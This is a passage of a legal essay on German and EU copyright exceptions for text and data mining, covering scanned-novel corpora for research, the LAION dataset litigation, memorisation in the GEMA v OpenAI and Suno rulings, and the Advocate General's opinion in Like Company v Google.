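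An index of novels could not link to the texts, because a printed book has no address from which a program can fetch its text. The index could name the edition, library and page range, but a person would then have to find the book and scan it. The text of a printed edition will not change, as a web page might, but users of the index would have to repeat the scanning that a shared corpus would save them.

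An exact comparison would also fail. Even when the PDF was identical, text recognition reproduced the stored version in only 36 per cent of cases, because the software does not always give the same result. Texts that two teams scanned from different copies of a paperback would match even less often. An approximate comparison would still be enough to confirm that the teams used the same edition.

Idahl and colleagues also say they may give named researchers temporary access to the full texts for non-commercial replication, without the right to pass them on. This closely resembles what section 60d(4) allows German institutions to do for quality checks. Publishing an index and giving access to the texts on these terms is probably the best way to make a study of scanned novels verifiable while the books are in copyright.

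### Facts without the wording

Copyright does not protect facts, so a university could extract the facts from a book and publish only those. In *Project Alexandria*, Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025) proposed using language models to convert scholarly texts into "knowledge units", structured entries that record things, their properties and the relations between them, without the author's style. Using multiple-choice questions about the original texts in four research fields, they found that the units preserved about 95 per cent of the factual knowledge. They argue that both German copyright law and the American fair use doctrine allow people to share the units.

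The argument is strongest for individual findings, such as a measurement or the date of a strike. It is weaker if the entries follow a textbook chapter point by point, because copyright can protect a non-fiction work's structure and line of reasoning as well as its wording. A database that combines facts from many books in its own order avoids most of this risk.

In a novel, though, a statement such as "the miner left before dawn" is the novelist's invention, not a fact about the world. Raue and Schöch note that plots, the traits of characters and the relationships between them can all be protected. A detailed table of who does what to whom could therefore infringe copyright even if it contained none of the novel's sentences. Knowledge units would also be useless for research on language or style, which is why many scholars want a corpus of novels.

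### Supervised access and excerpts

Researchers who need the full text in its original order can visit the corpus instead. According to Raue and Schöch, they can typically use their own analysis software on the terminals that libraries and archives provide on their premises under sections 60e(4) and 60f(1). However, the legislature did not want to permit access from outside, even over a secure connection, so a scholar in another country may have to travel to check a single table. Visitors also cannot combine the texts with other material or take the corpus away.

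Researchers may also share excerpts of up to 15 per cent of a work under section 60c. Kleinkopf wrote her legal opinion for XSample, a project in Stuttgart that examined whether researchers may pass on at least parts of a mining corpus so that others can follow their work. Excerpts of this length are enough to show how a team annotated unreliable narrators, for example, but not to repeat its analysis of whole novels.

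Section 60c has the advantage over section 60d(4) of covering the recipients' own non-commercial research as well as joint research. Because its 15 per cent limit does not apply to out-of-commerce works, a university could give a defined group of scholars the complete text of a 1958 novel that is no longer sold, for a new study of their own. If the novel were still on sale, the scholars would have to make their own scan.

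## The LAION case, 2021 to 2026

The LAION case, a dispute about a stock photograph, is the closest German precedent for a library that wants to scan novels before any researcher has asked for them. Two Hamburg courts ruled on it, in 2024 and 2025, and it was still pending at the BGH on 6 December 2026. Both courts had to decide what counts as mining, when building a dataset is research, and how a rightsholder can object, though neither dealt with books.

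### The photograph and the dataset

LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for machine learning. In the second half of 2021 it took an existing American list of image addresses and the descriptions that websites had attached to the images. Its software downloaded the images, compared each with its description and discarded the pairs that did not match well enough. LAION then entered the remaining addresses and descriptions in a new table, LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion entries and contains no images. Anyone training an image generator with it has to download the images from the listed addresses.

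One of the downloaded images was by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin. The software took it from the website of an agency that sold licences for it, downloading the free preview with the agency's watermark rather than the version for paying customers. Terms on another page of the site barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or download anything from it.

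According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in one of LAION's datasets in April 2023 and asked the association to remove them. LAION replied that it held only links, and Kneschke sued for an injunction. Since the dataset contains no images, his claim concerned the single download LAION had needed for its check.

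The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 (310 O 227/23). Pesch (2025), a law professor who published an English translation with commentary, calls the ruling the first German and probably the first European decision on text and data mining for machine learning.

LAION had relied partly on section 44a, the exception for fleeting copies, arguing that its software deleted the images after the check. Kneschke disputed that it had deleted his. The court rejected the section 44a defence without deciding whether it had. LAION had not stated how long it kept the files, and any deletion happened only because LAION had deliberately programmed it. The download was also not a by-product of the analysis, because LAION had fetched the images in order to analyse them.

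This is a strict reading, because somebody has to program every automatic deletion. If other courts follow it, section 44a will be of little use to a library whose script loads a full text, counts the words and deletes the file. The library would need a mining exception for that step too.

### Checking a caption as mining

The Regional Court readily treated the caption check as mining. The software analysed each picture to determine whether it matched its description, and such a match is a correlation, one of the kinds of information that the statutory definition names.

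Kneschke argued that the exceptions cover only information hidden in data, whereas scraping images for AI exploits their creative content and ultimately produces competing pictures. The argument came from Haimo Schack, who had earlier proposed treating mining as free use but regards copying for AI training as an infringement. The court answered that this argument failed to distinguish between compiling a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to make pictures. When LAION downloaded the photo, nobody could know how well training would work or what a model would produce, so in the court's view the later use could not determine whether the first copy was lawful.

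The court applied the same reasoning to the three-step test. Kneschke had not claimed that comparing a picture with its caption harmed his sales. The court held that the mere possibility of later competition was not enough to violate the test. It reasoned that someone might always use the results of mining to train a competing system, so a stricter standard would prohibit all mining.

This goes too far as a general argument. LAION published its table for machine learning, and a court can consider a declared purpose without speculating about the future. The reasoning is sounder for a corpus that literary historians build to trace themes in post-war novels.

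Pesch approves of the separation into steps. She criticises the court for doubting that anyone can clearly distinguish hidden information from creative content, because the mining exceptions exist only to free the information.

Kneschke appealed, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025 (5 U 104/24). It agreed that the check was itself mining, regardless of any training that may follow. According to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary of the judgment by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court also refused to limit the exceptions to traditional data analysis, because the legislature had wanted to enable machine learning.

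### Building a dataset as research

To benefit from section 60d, LAION also had to have copied the photo for scientific research. Under its statutes, LAION's purpose was to promote research, and Kneschke argued that promoting research is not the same as doing it.

The Regional Court defined research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge and emphasized the word "pursuit". People often have to collect data before they can draw conclusions, so a step can count as research if it aims at later knowledge, even if the research fails. The court saw this aim in LAION's publication of the table free of charge, which made it available to researchers working on neural networks. It therefore did not matter whether LAION also developed its own models.

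The court took its definition of scientific research from German commentaries on section 60c, the general research exception. In *Mission without definition no more?* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Stephen Wyber of the international library federation IFLA finds only hints of a definition in EU information law. The 2001 copyright directive refers to non-commercial research, which implies that commercial research exists too. However, a recital of the 2022 Data Governance Act excludes research by companies seeking to develop or improve products. The European Commission has proposed a definition for data protection law, and Wyber expects courts to use it as a guide elsewhere.

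The Higher Regional Court looked at the process as a whole. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes the creation of the dataset as methodical, verifiable and directed at later knowledge, and therefore as applied research. A project that publishes its whole table is easy to verify, but a team with a closed corpus of novels would have to make its work verifiable through documentation and supervised access.

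Developers of commercial image generators also use LAION-5B, and Kneschke argued that this disqualified LAION, but both courts disagreed. The Regional Court based its decision on LAION's own purpose. LAION gave the table away for free, and nobody had shown that it was developing a paid product. The court took this test from a recital of the 2001 directive, under which the nature of the activity matters, not the organisation or its funding. The test fits section 60d(2) slightly awkwardly, since the criterion there concerns the organisation's purposes. The Higher Regional Court added that an open-source approach inevitably makes results available to everyone, including companies. Picture agencies had complained about this effect in the government's 2021 consultation.

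Kneschke also tried to show that companies controlled LAION. One of its founders was head of machine learning operations at an AI company, and another member worked there as a research scientist. Kneschke submitted a 2021 chat in which, as he read it, a co-founder agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for 5,000 dollars. The Regional Court left open what the chat meant. Early access alone would not have excluded LAION from the research exception, because the company would also have needed decisive influence over it. Two members' jobs do not prove such influence. The plaintiff has to prove that the exclusion applies, which is hard without access to the association's files.

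Kneschke receives no payment for the use either. Heise's *AI Training* reports that the Higher Regional Court attributed this to the legislature's decision to make such uses free.

### The agency's ban on bots

Rightsholders cannot opt out of section 60d, so the agency's ban mattered only for section 44b. The Regional Court did not have to decide whether the ban was effective, but it discussed the question at length and leaned towards Kneschke's view that it was. The Higher Regional Court held that the ban was ineffective.

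The two courts agreed that a photographer can rely on a reservation declared by his agency. The Regional Court treated the agency as a rightsholder, although it had only non-exclusive rights, because it could grant sublicences and in practice decided who used the picture. Politik & Kultur's *KI und das Urheberrecht* takes the narrower view that generally only exclusive rightsholders can declare an effective reservation. The difference rarely affects novels, since publishers normally acquire exclusive rights. But an author who has also placed a text on a website under a non-exclusive licence should not rely on the website operator's reservation.

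LAION argued that the agency could not have meant the ban as a reservation under section 44b, because the ban dated from January 2021 at the latest, months before that section took effect. The Regional Court considered this irrelevant, because a rightsholder need not have a particular statute in mind. It also accepted that one declaration can cover all the works on a site.

If this reasoning is right, a 1985 notice in a book that forbids electronic processing is not invalid merely because section 44b came later. The Higher Regional Court was stricter about the wording. According to Hogan Lovells, it noted that the ban did not mention text and data mining, so software would have had to interpret the text to recognise the ban. That objection is much weaker for printed notices, which a person reads.

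The main disagreement was about machine readability. The Regional Court considered a reservation machine-readable if software can understand it, so plain language may be enough. It relied on the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect reservations, including with state-of-the-art technologies. The court took these technologies to include programs that understand ordinary text. It also found it contradictory to let companies build ever better text-reading models under the exception without expecting them to use such models to read reservations.

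The court acknowledged that most legal writers disagreed. Some cited the EU's 2019 directive on public sector information, under which software must be able to recognise machine-readable data easily. The court replied that the directive serves only the public's interest in access, whereas the rule on reservations must balance the interests of two sides.

Others called the argument circular, because a program that uses AI to search for reservations is already mining. According to the court, however, only the copying needs a legal basis, and section 44a could cover the fleeting copies made during such a search. This fits poorly with the court's refusal to apply section 44a to the copies that LAION deleted automatically.

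Both courts judged machine-readability by the technology available when the copy was made, in 2021. The Regional Court thought LAION probably had suitable technology, since its software could already process the content of captions. The Higher Regional Court rightly rejected that inference. LAION's software checked how well a short caption matched a picture. To comply with the agency's ban, it would have had to find a separate page, pick one item out of a list of restrictions and determine that a ban on bots covered the intended analysis.

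Kneschke lost this point because he had not shown that software could read the ban in 2021. Under the government's notes to the 2021 act, the user must prove that there was no reservation, but a rightsholder who wrote the reservation in plain language apparently has to prove that machines could understand it at the time.

The result for 2021 is a poor guide to a download made in 2026, when language models can easily read terms of use. Rightsholders can avoid the uncertainty by using established technical signals. Pesch mentions robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not access, and a World Wide Web Consortium protocol designed for mining reservations, which the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* uses. *Politik & Kultur* recommends a standard phrase such as "Text und Data Mining vorbehalten" (text and data mining reserved), ideally with an English version.

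### The hearing at the Federal Court of Justice

The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal because no supreme court had ruled on copyright and AI training. The BGH heard the case on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute (*Datensatz für KI-Training*), presiding judge Thomas Koch stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not any later training. He confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it.

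Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and the software compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining, because it produced information about whether the picture and text matched.

The wording favours LAION, since neither the German Act nor the directive sets a minimum number of works, although recital 8 describes mining as a way of processing large amounts of information. The photographer's argument still has some merit. LAION checked billions of pairs, but the result for each pair did not depend on the others, so the check may not have revealed a pattern in the ordinary sense.

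If this argument succeeded, it would do little harm to research on books. Counting words across 600 novels and comparing the results by decade would still be mining. Automated checks on a single text, such as testing whether a scan is legible, would be harder to defend on their own, but researchers could justify them as preparation for the larger analysis.

The BGH may not be able to settle the case alone because, as Koch explained, it must refer open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported six days after the hearing that the BGH was poised to refer the case. The dispute raises questions about mining, machine-readable reservations and the research exception while the European Commission is considering whether to revise the rules. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives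 17 December 2026 as the date of the BGH's decision. If the BGH refers the case, it will rule on Kneschke's photograph only after the European court has answered, which usually takes more than a year.

### Corpora for researchers not yet known

If building a dataset for unknown users counts as research, a library could scan its novels now and give the files to scholars when they ask. Stieper recognises that the Regional Court's view would permit such stockpiling, but he rejects it. He requires a concrete mining project from which the copying institution itself hopes to learn something.

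His main argument rests on the phrase "in order to carry out" in Article 3(1) of the DSM Directive. The German text lacked this phrase until it was corrected in October 2019, and referred instead, in a garbled passage, to copies made "for" text and data mining. Section 60d(1) still resembles the earlier version, because it allows copies "for" mining without specifying who will do the mining. Read alone, it could cover a library that copies works so that others can analyse them. But German courts have to interpret it in line with the corrected article.

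If the caption check was mining, LAION passes this part of the test, because it made the copy and carried out the analysis itself. Stieper's objection then depends on the words "for the purposes of scientific research". Article 3(1) does not expressly require the research to be the copier's own. Stieper infers this requirement from the context. His inference is plausible but not compelling, since an institute can analyse material to supply data for other people's studies. Recital 8 refers to heritage institutions' own research, so it supports his reading more for libraries than for LAION.

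A library that scans and stores ten thousand novels is in a weaker position than LAION because it leaves the mining to future researchers. The Regional Court's broad definition of research does not solve this problem, since Article 3(1) requires mining as well as a research purpose.

The library could try to supply the missing analysis by running a program that identifies each book's language or finds duplicates. This probably counts as mining if matching images with captions does. But nobody would believe that the library had scanned ten thousand novels to find duplicates. The analysis would not change the purpose of the scans, which would still amount to a parallel archive.

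Radtke's article on language models in legal research, *Das Urheberrecht als (KI‑)Innovationsbremse in der Rechtswissenschaft?* (2025), also opposes stockpiling. Radtke argues from the rules on storage that, under recital 15, institutions may have a legitimate interest in keeping copies "in certain cases", and that a general reserve of texts is not such a case. Stieper adopts this argument. It is weaker than the argument from Article 3(1), because Article 3(2) itself allows institutions to keep copies for scientific research generally, and because Article 3(2) presupposes that they made the copies lawfully, which is the point in dispute. Kuschel and Rostam likewise conclude that section 60d does not cover a dataset of protected works made only for other people's future research.

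The practical case for stockpiling is still strong. Scanning and correcting a novel costs the same whether one team uses it or twenty, and a team with a three-year grant cannot spend two years scanning. According to Stieper, Katharina de la Durantaye supports the Regional Court's approach as a proposal for future law. Ostendorff (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, examines whether open training datasets serve a scientific purpose under section 60d and proposes new legislation.

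Even on the strict view, it is unclear how concrete a project has to be. Scholars use the phrase "concrete project", but it does not appear in Article 3(1). Freedom of research made it hard to say when a project ended under the 2018 version, and the same freedom makes it equally hard to dictate how narrowly a project must be defined at the start. A department with a standing programme on the German novel since 1945 would probably qualify, even if it had not yet formulated every question, because it intends to analyse the texts itself. A library that merely expects demand has no such intention, but it can wait for a commission from a university or start its own research project.

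### From a list of links to full texts

Stieper himself suggests that LAION might be a special case because its dataset contained no works and LAION had made it by mining works that it had stored for that purpose. He concedes that section 60d could have applied, if at all, only for this reason.

The Regional Court inferred from LAION's free publication of the table that its purpose was research and was non-commercial. A library cannot offer that evidence for a corpus of protected novels, because publishing the novels would infringe copyright. It would have to show its purpose another way, and a general wish to support research is hard to distinguish from ordinary library service.

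Lawful scans would not solve the problem of distribution either, because section 60d(4) does not cover sharing the corpus with an outside scholar working on a separate question. Sending it to named people one at a time is not safe either. In Tom Kabinet, the Court of Justice counted people who gain access in succession as well as those who have it at the same time, so individual recipients can together form a public.

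Storage hardly mattered in the Hamburg proceedings, where LAION maintained that it had deleted the images. Pesch points out that the Regional Court did not discuss how long LAION could have kept them. Long-term storage is the whole purpose of a stock corpus, but the judgments give no guidance on it.

The harm to rightsholders also differs. LAION-5B links to pictures on other websites, so users have to go there to see them, and a photographer who takes a picture down also disables the link. A scanned novel stays on the library's server whatever the publisher does, and it can replace the book. The Regional Court treated the three-step test briefly, in a case where the plaintiff alleged no harm from the check itself, so its reasoning cannot simply be applied to ten thousand readable books.

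The LAION rulings are most useful for derived text formats. To publish word counts for a thousand novels, a library has to copy each book in full, analyse it by computer and release only the unprotected result, much as LAION did with its pictures. Karina Grisse doubted in 2020 that a mining exception covers such copying if it serves other people's future research rather than a particular project. Under the Hamburg courts' reasoning, the copying is covered because the library carries out the analysis itself and anyone can use what it publishes. If the BGH or the Court of Justice confirms that reasoning, libraries could prepare such data from novels still in copyright without waiting for a research team to ask. If either court requires a concrete project, libraries will need their own research question or a partner who has one.

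## Is training a language model a form of mining?

The Hamburg courts ruled on the making of a dataset, not on training. Whether training counts as mining becomes the main question once a university trains a language model on its scanned novels. Sections 44b and 60d share one definition of mining, so if training falls outside it, neither section covers the copies that training requires. Even if training falls within the definition, any text that the finished model retains may still be a problem.

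A language model is trained by predicting text. Software feeds the model a passage, such as "The miner left the house before", and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then compares these probabilities with the author's actual next word, "dawn", and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make that word more probable. After many billions of such steps, the weights, which are only numbers, reflect grammar, common phrases, facts and habits of style. Sometimes they fit one passage so closely that the model can reproduce it almost word for word, which is called memorisation.

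### The case against

Tim Dornis, a law professor, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, made the fullest case against treating training as mining in *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* (2024), a study for the authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht. They distinguish the information in a text from its expression. In their view, mining extracts information, for example how often novels of the 1970s mention strikes. They argue that training a generative model also uses the texts' expression, because the model learns from the choice and order of words. The Court of Justice held in Infopaq that an author's creation lies in that choice and order. Dornis and Stober conclude that training exploits the part of the work that copyright protects. Haimo Schack likewise confines the mining exceptions to uncovering information hidden in data.

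Their historical argument is that the legislature never considered such systems. The directive dates from 2019, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rightsholders receive no payment for mining because the legislature assumed that analysing texts does them little harm. On this view, a court that applies the exceptions to generative models harms authors in a way that no parliament considered.

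Opponents also rely on the three-step test. They argue that a model trained on novels can write novels that compete with the books it learned from. They add that a free exception undercuts the sale of training licences, and that the music collecting society GEMA already has a model for licensing AI training. *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, argues that courts must take the three steps in their logical order. A court that found a conflict with normal exploitation at the second step could not go on to weigh the benefits of AI against the harm to authors.

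### The majority's answer

Most German writers who have taken a position, Stieper among them, reject the distinction between information and expression as a limit on mining. The statutory definition covers patterns of every kind, including patterns of language. Classic text mining has always studied syntax too. Scholars count function words and measure sentences, for example, to work out who wrote an anonymous novel. An author's preference for short main clauses is a fact about expression, and copyright does not protect such facts. If analysing an author's wording fell outside the exceptions, much of computer-based literary studies would too.

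Dornis and Stober can reply that a scholar who mines texts gets a finding, whereas training produces a model that can write. People do use these results differently, but the legal definition of mining depends on the analysis, and the probability that one word follows another is plainly a correlation. Their argument is stronger as a case for a new law than as an interpretation of the current one.

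The argument that lawmakers did not foresee generative AI in 2019 is weaker still. The German government's 2021 explanatory notes to the exceptions named machine learning as a basic technology for artificial intelligence. The AI Act's duty to respect rightsholders' reservations would also make little sense if Article 4 of the 2019 directive did not apply to training. Neither text proves that anyone in 2019 expected chatbots that write fiction, and a later act cannot settle what an earlier directive means. But legislatures usually write exceptions for kinds of acts, and courts apply them to later technology.

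The three-step test applies differently to the two German provisions. Section 44b lets publishers who want to sell training licences reserve the use, so the exception leaves that market open to those who do so in time. Section 60d gives them no such right, so its defenders have to rely on its narrow circle of beneficiaries, its research purpose and its limits on sharing. They can add that copyright has never protected authors against competition from new works in the same genre that do not copy protected passages. Opponents are concerned about scale, since a model can produce such works far faster than a human imitator. The three-step test is poorly suited to assessing that kind of harm because it was designed to judge individual uses of a work.

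*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat from December 2025, also argues that the definition of mining covers both building a corpus from lawfully accessible sources and copying during training. In response to the view that the three-step test excludes generative training altogether, it argues that courts should assess each case instead of drawing general conclusions.

### How GEMA proved memorisation

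The dispute so far concerns the copies that go into training, but a Munich judgment drew attention to the copies that may remain afterwards. The Munich Regional Court I decided GEMA v OpenAI (42 O 14139/24) on 11 November 2025, in a judgment published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". GEMA sued the Irish and American companies behind ChatGPT over GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

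OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, so GEMA's lawyers only had to show that the models had kept them. They asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words, chorus or first verse of a song were. Its answers deviated from the originals in places, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognisable. The lawyers had switched off web search in the custom versions of the chatbot they used, so those versions could not have looked the lyrics up.

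Those custom versions had instructions describing the chatbot as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. The instructions encouraged quotation but did not supply any lyrics. OpenAI mainly objected that users can provoke almost any output. To prove this, it submitted a riddle with thirteen tasks. The tasks included finding another word for "without breath", multiplying six by six, and giving the surname of the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. Together, the answers produced lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

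The court used the riddle as an argument against OpenAI. It reasoned that someone who needs thirteen carefully chosen tasks to obtain four lines has already written those lines into the questions, whereas GEMA had received verses after giving little more than a title. The court also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

The court distinguished memorisation from ordinary learning. Under its definition, a model memorises a text when its weights contain the text itself and not only information about it. The court accepted two ways of proving this. If the training data are known, one can compare them with the model's answers to simple prompts. If they are unknown, researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to each word, which is unusually high in memorised passages. Researchers suspect that the main cause of memorisation is repetition in the training data.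 That fits popular lyrics, which appear on many websites, and it makes the case a weaker guide to a novel that occurs only once in a corpus.

### Copies inside the weights

OpenAI argued that its models store no texts and only reflect relationships between words learned from the training data as a whole. The court did not decide how memorisation works in detail. It was enough for a reproduction in the usual sense that the weights are physically fixed and that a user with a screen can make the lyrics appear by asking a simple question.

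It did not matter to the court that the lyrics exist in the model only as probabilities spread across many weights. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but is still a copy of it, and to certain JPEG image files, in which the data for one part of the picture are scattered through the file. OpenAI did not have to be able to identify where "Männer" is stored.

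Some scholars find this too broad, because a lyric appears only after the user starts a calculation. The comparison with MP3 is imperfect. An engineer who compresses a song intends to keep it, and the file plays it every time, whereas OpenAI described memorisation as a rare error that it was trying to remove. But the reproduction right does not depend on intention, and the court's test covers only texts that someone can retrieve in recognisable form, so it does not make every model a copy of all its training data.

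### Why section 44b covered the dataset but not the model

The court divided the process into three phases: collecting texts and converting them into a usable format, training the model, and using it. It agreed with the majority on the definition of mining, holding that section 44b applies to language models in principle and covers the copying in the first phase. It rejected the argument that the legislature had not foreseen such models, citing a 2018 Commission communication on AI and recital 3 of the directive, under which the rules should be future-proof. It also accepted that mining can extract syntactic rules, common terms and links in meaning, and that developers may turn such information into weights.

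Memorised lyrics were different because the model contained the works themselves. Article 4 permits copies "for the purposes of" mining, and the court found that a copy inside the finished model serves no further analysis. OpenAI's defence supported this finding, since the company maintained that it had not wanted the copies. The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy. The legislature had made mining free of charge because it assumed that extracting information does not affect the market for the work. A retrievable copy undermines that assumption, and the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the developer.

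Some of the court's reasoning is open to criticism. The court read section 44b as requiring that the copy be necessary for mining, although the final bill had dropped this condition. It also cited recital 17 to show that harm must be minimal, but the German government had applied that recital only to research mining. The result does not depend on either point, because section 44b expressly covers only copies made "for" mining, which excludes a copy that serves no analysis.

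A more serious difficulty is the court's holding that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation with the available technology. According to the judgment, researchers have found no method that fully prevents models from repeating training texts. Together, these statements would exclude all training on protected works from the exception, although the court had just confirmed that the exception applies to training in principle. On a narrower reading, developers infringe copyright only in the works that their model retains. The order fits this reading, since it concerns nine lyrics and does not prohibit training as such. An editorial headnote to the judgment states that section 44b does not cover copying during training, which goes further than the court's reasons require.

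OpenAI also relied on section 57, the rule on insignificant accessories. The court rejected this because there was no main work to which the lyrics could be an accessory, since OpenAI had not explained why a whole training dataset should count as a work. The guest post on IPKat treats memorisation as such an incidental inclusion, an unintended error in a permitted activity. The court's reason is not obvious, because section 57 refers to the actual subject of a reproduction, not to a main work. Even so, it is hard to call a complete lyric insignificant when a user can ask for it by title.

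The court also found that the songwriters had not consented to training by letting their lyrics appear online, because training a model is not a usual use that authors must expect when they put a text on the web. OpenAI could not rely on section 60d because it had not asserted that it met the criteria for a research organisation. The court therefore did not rule on universities.

The court ordered the companies to stop copying the lyrics in their models and displaying them in answers, to disclose their revenue from doing so, and to pay damages. It found them at least negligent. A 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already extracted more than 600 verbatim samples of training text from an earlier OpenAI model. The court conceded that no supreme court had settled the scope of the mining exceptions and that no view had clearly become dominant, but held that this uncertainty did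 not excuse the companies. An appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court (6 U 3662/25 e).

### GEMA v Suno

The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case about Suno, an American service that generates songs (42 O 763/25). Suno had trained its models in the United States, but the versions for German users ran on servers in Germany. The court prohibited Suno from copying six pieces of music for training in the United States and from storing them as weights in Germany (LG München I, 2026).

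Suno used stream-ripping software to download the recordings from YouTube, bypassing a technical measure meant to prevent downloads. The mining exceptions in sections 44b and 60d both require lawful access, so recordings obtained this way are unlikely to qualify under either. American law in principle governs copying in the United States, so the German exceptions matter mainly for the copies stored in Germany.

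The evidence of memorisation was less direct than in the OpenAI case. GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, the style and the title, and Suno's service supplied the music. According to Conventus Law, the lyrics were not part of the claim. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times, and for "Big in Japan" 124 times. By its own account, GEMA then chose the output that showed the infringement most vividly. A melody that appears once in 176 attempts is weaker evidence than a lyric returned after a plain question, although a long and distinctive melody is still unlikely to recur by accident. Anyone who tests a model should therefore record how many attempts each result took.

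The court also prohibited Suno from communicating the six works to the public by offering the model, or an application that uses it, in Germany. On that approach, anyone who offers a model containing a protected work also offers the work.

### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

Like Company v Google (C-250/25) is the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court. Two ask whether training a language model on press articles reproduces them and whether the mining exception in Article 4 covers it. The other two concern the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

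Szpunar advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible because they were hypothetical. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The claim also rested on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications, and training is not an online use.

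Advocate General Szpunar nevertheless told the Court, for completeness, that the mining exception as a rule permits the use of protected works to train a language model (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. He thought that training involves reproductions, so developers need the exception. After examining its wording, context and purpose, he applied the three-step test and concluded that the exception is a special case that neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms rightsholders. His view contradicts Dornis and Stober on both the definition of mining and the three-step test.

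*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports two limits on developers. They need lawful access, so they may not collect texts from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect rightsholders' reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to declare a reservation, and even a clause in a website's terms of use can suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. In the LAION case, the Hamburg Regional Court had also leaned towards accepting reservations written in plain language.

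Szpunar discusses the trained model under a separate heading from training and the stages before it. His general answer on training therefore does not settle the Munich court's question of whether text memorised in the weights is a copy, and the Court's press release does not cover that point. A court could accept all of his general answer and still hold, as the Munich judges did, that retaining a lyric in the model goes beyond mining.

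Szpunar's test for chatbot answers is clearer. The publishers' right does not protect facts. An answer can infringe if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot gained access unlawfully. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has taken no credible and effective measures against them. He was writing about articles that a chatbot fetches from the web when a user asks a question, so the test does not apply directly to memorised novels.

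*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel 2026) criticises the opinion's economics. It counts 34 premises about markets, 18 of them without a source, and singles out the premise that publishers can bargain, which it says no competition authority has found. If Schrepel is right, the reservation is a weaker safeguard than the majority assumes, because a publisher who can refuse but cannot negotiate keeps control of the work but earns nothing from licensing it. This objection affects commercial training much more than research, where publishers have no right to refuse.

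The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* (2026), it said the facts behind the reference were unclear. It warned that a rash decision could push Europe into a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, without solving the problems of consent and of sharing revenue with authors.

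The Court's judges began deliberating after the opinion, which does not bind them, and have not yet ruled. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they can decide the case without ruling on training, and German courts will have his provisional view but no binding answer.

### A university model trained on scanned novels

Suppose the university group trains a language model on its 600 scanned novels to study how German prose changed after the war. On the majority view, section 60d(1) covers the copies that the training software loads into memory, because the software analyses the texts and the purpose is research. The Munich court's reasoning on section 44b supports this, as does Szpunar's view of Article 4, since the research exceptions use the same definition of text and data mining. If Dornis and Stober are right about that definition, however, section 60d does not cover the training either,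 and the university needs a licence for every novel in copyright.

The purpose must remain research. A model that helps to answer questions about the novels easily fits that purpose, but a writing assistant for all students, trained on the same files, looks more like a service. The group must also have lawful access to the novels, so it may not fill gaps in its list from a shadow library, even though no publisher can opt out of its research.

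At about 300 words a page, 180,000 pages contain some 54 million words, which is very little for a language model. The group would either train a model on the same novels many times or continue training an existing one. Repeated passes can have much the same effect as duplicates in the data, so a small corpus can produce more memorisation than its size suggests. The group should remove second editions and anthologies that reprint the same chapters, and stop training once the model no longer improves on novels it was not trained on.

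If nobody can retrieve recognisable passages from the model, the weights contain only information about the novels, and the university may keep them without relying on any exception. If the model has memorised passages, the Munich court's reasoning also makes it harder to rely on section 60d, because that section too permits copies only "for" mining. The right to keep copies in section 60d(5) does not clearly solve this problem, since under the directive it applies to copies that were lawful when the institution made them.

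Unlike OpenAI, the university could argue that everything in the weights serves its researchers' continuing analysis of the model, for example when they measure how probable a sentence from 1955 is under a model trained on novels from the 1990s. This is plausible if only the group uses the model, but much less so once outsiders can chat with it. Section 60c may also protect the group's own research, because it requires no mining purpose and a model will rarely retain more of a novel than the 75 per cent it allows. No German court has tested either argument.

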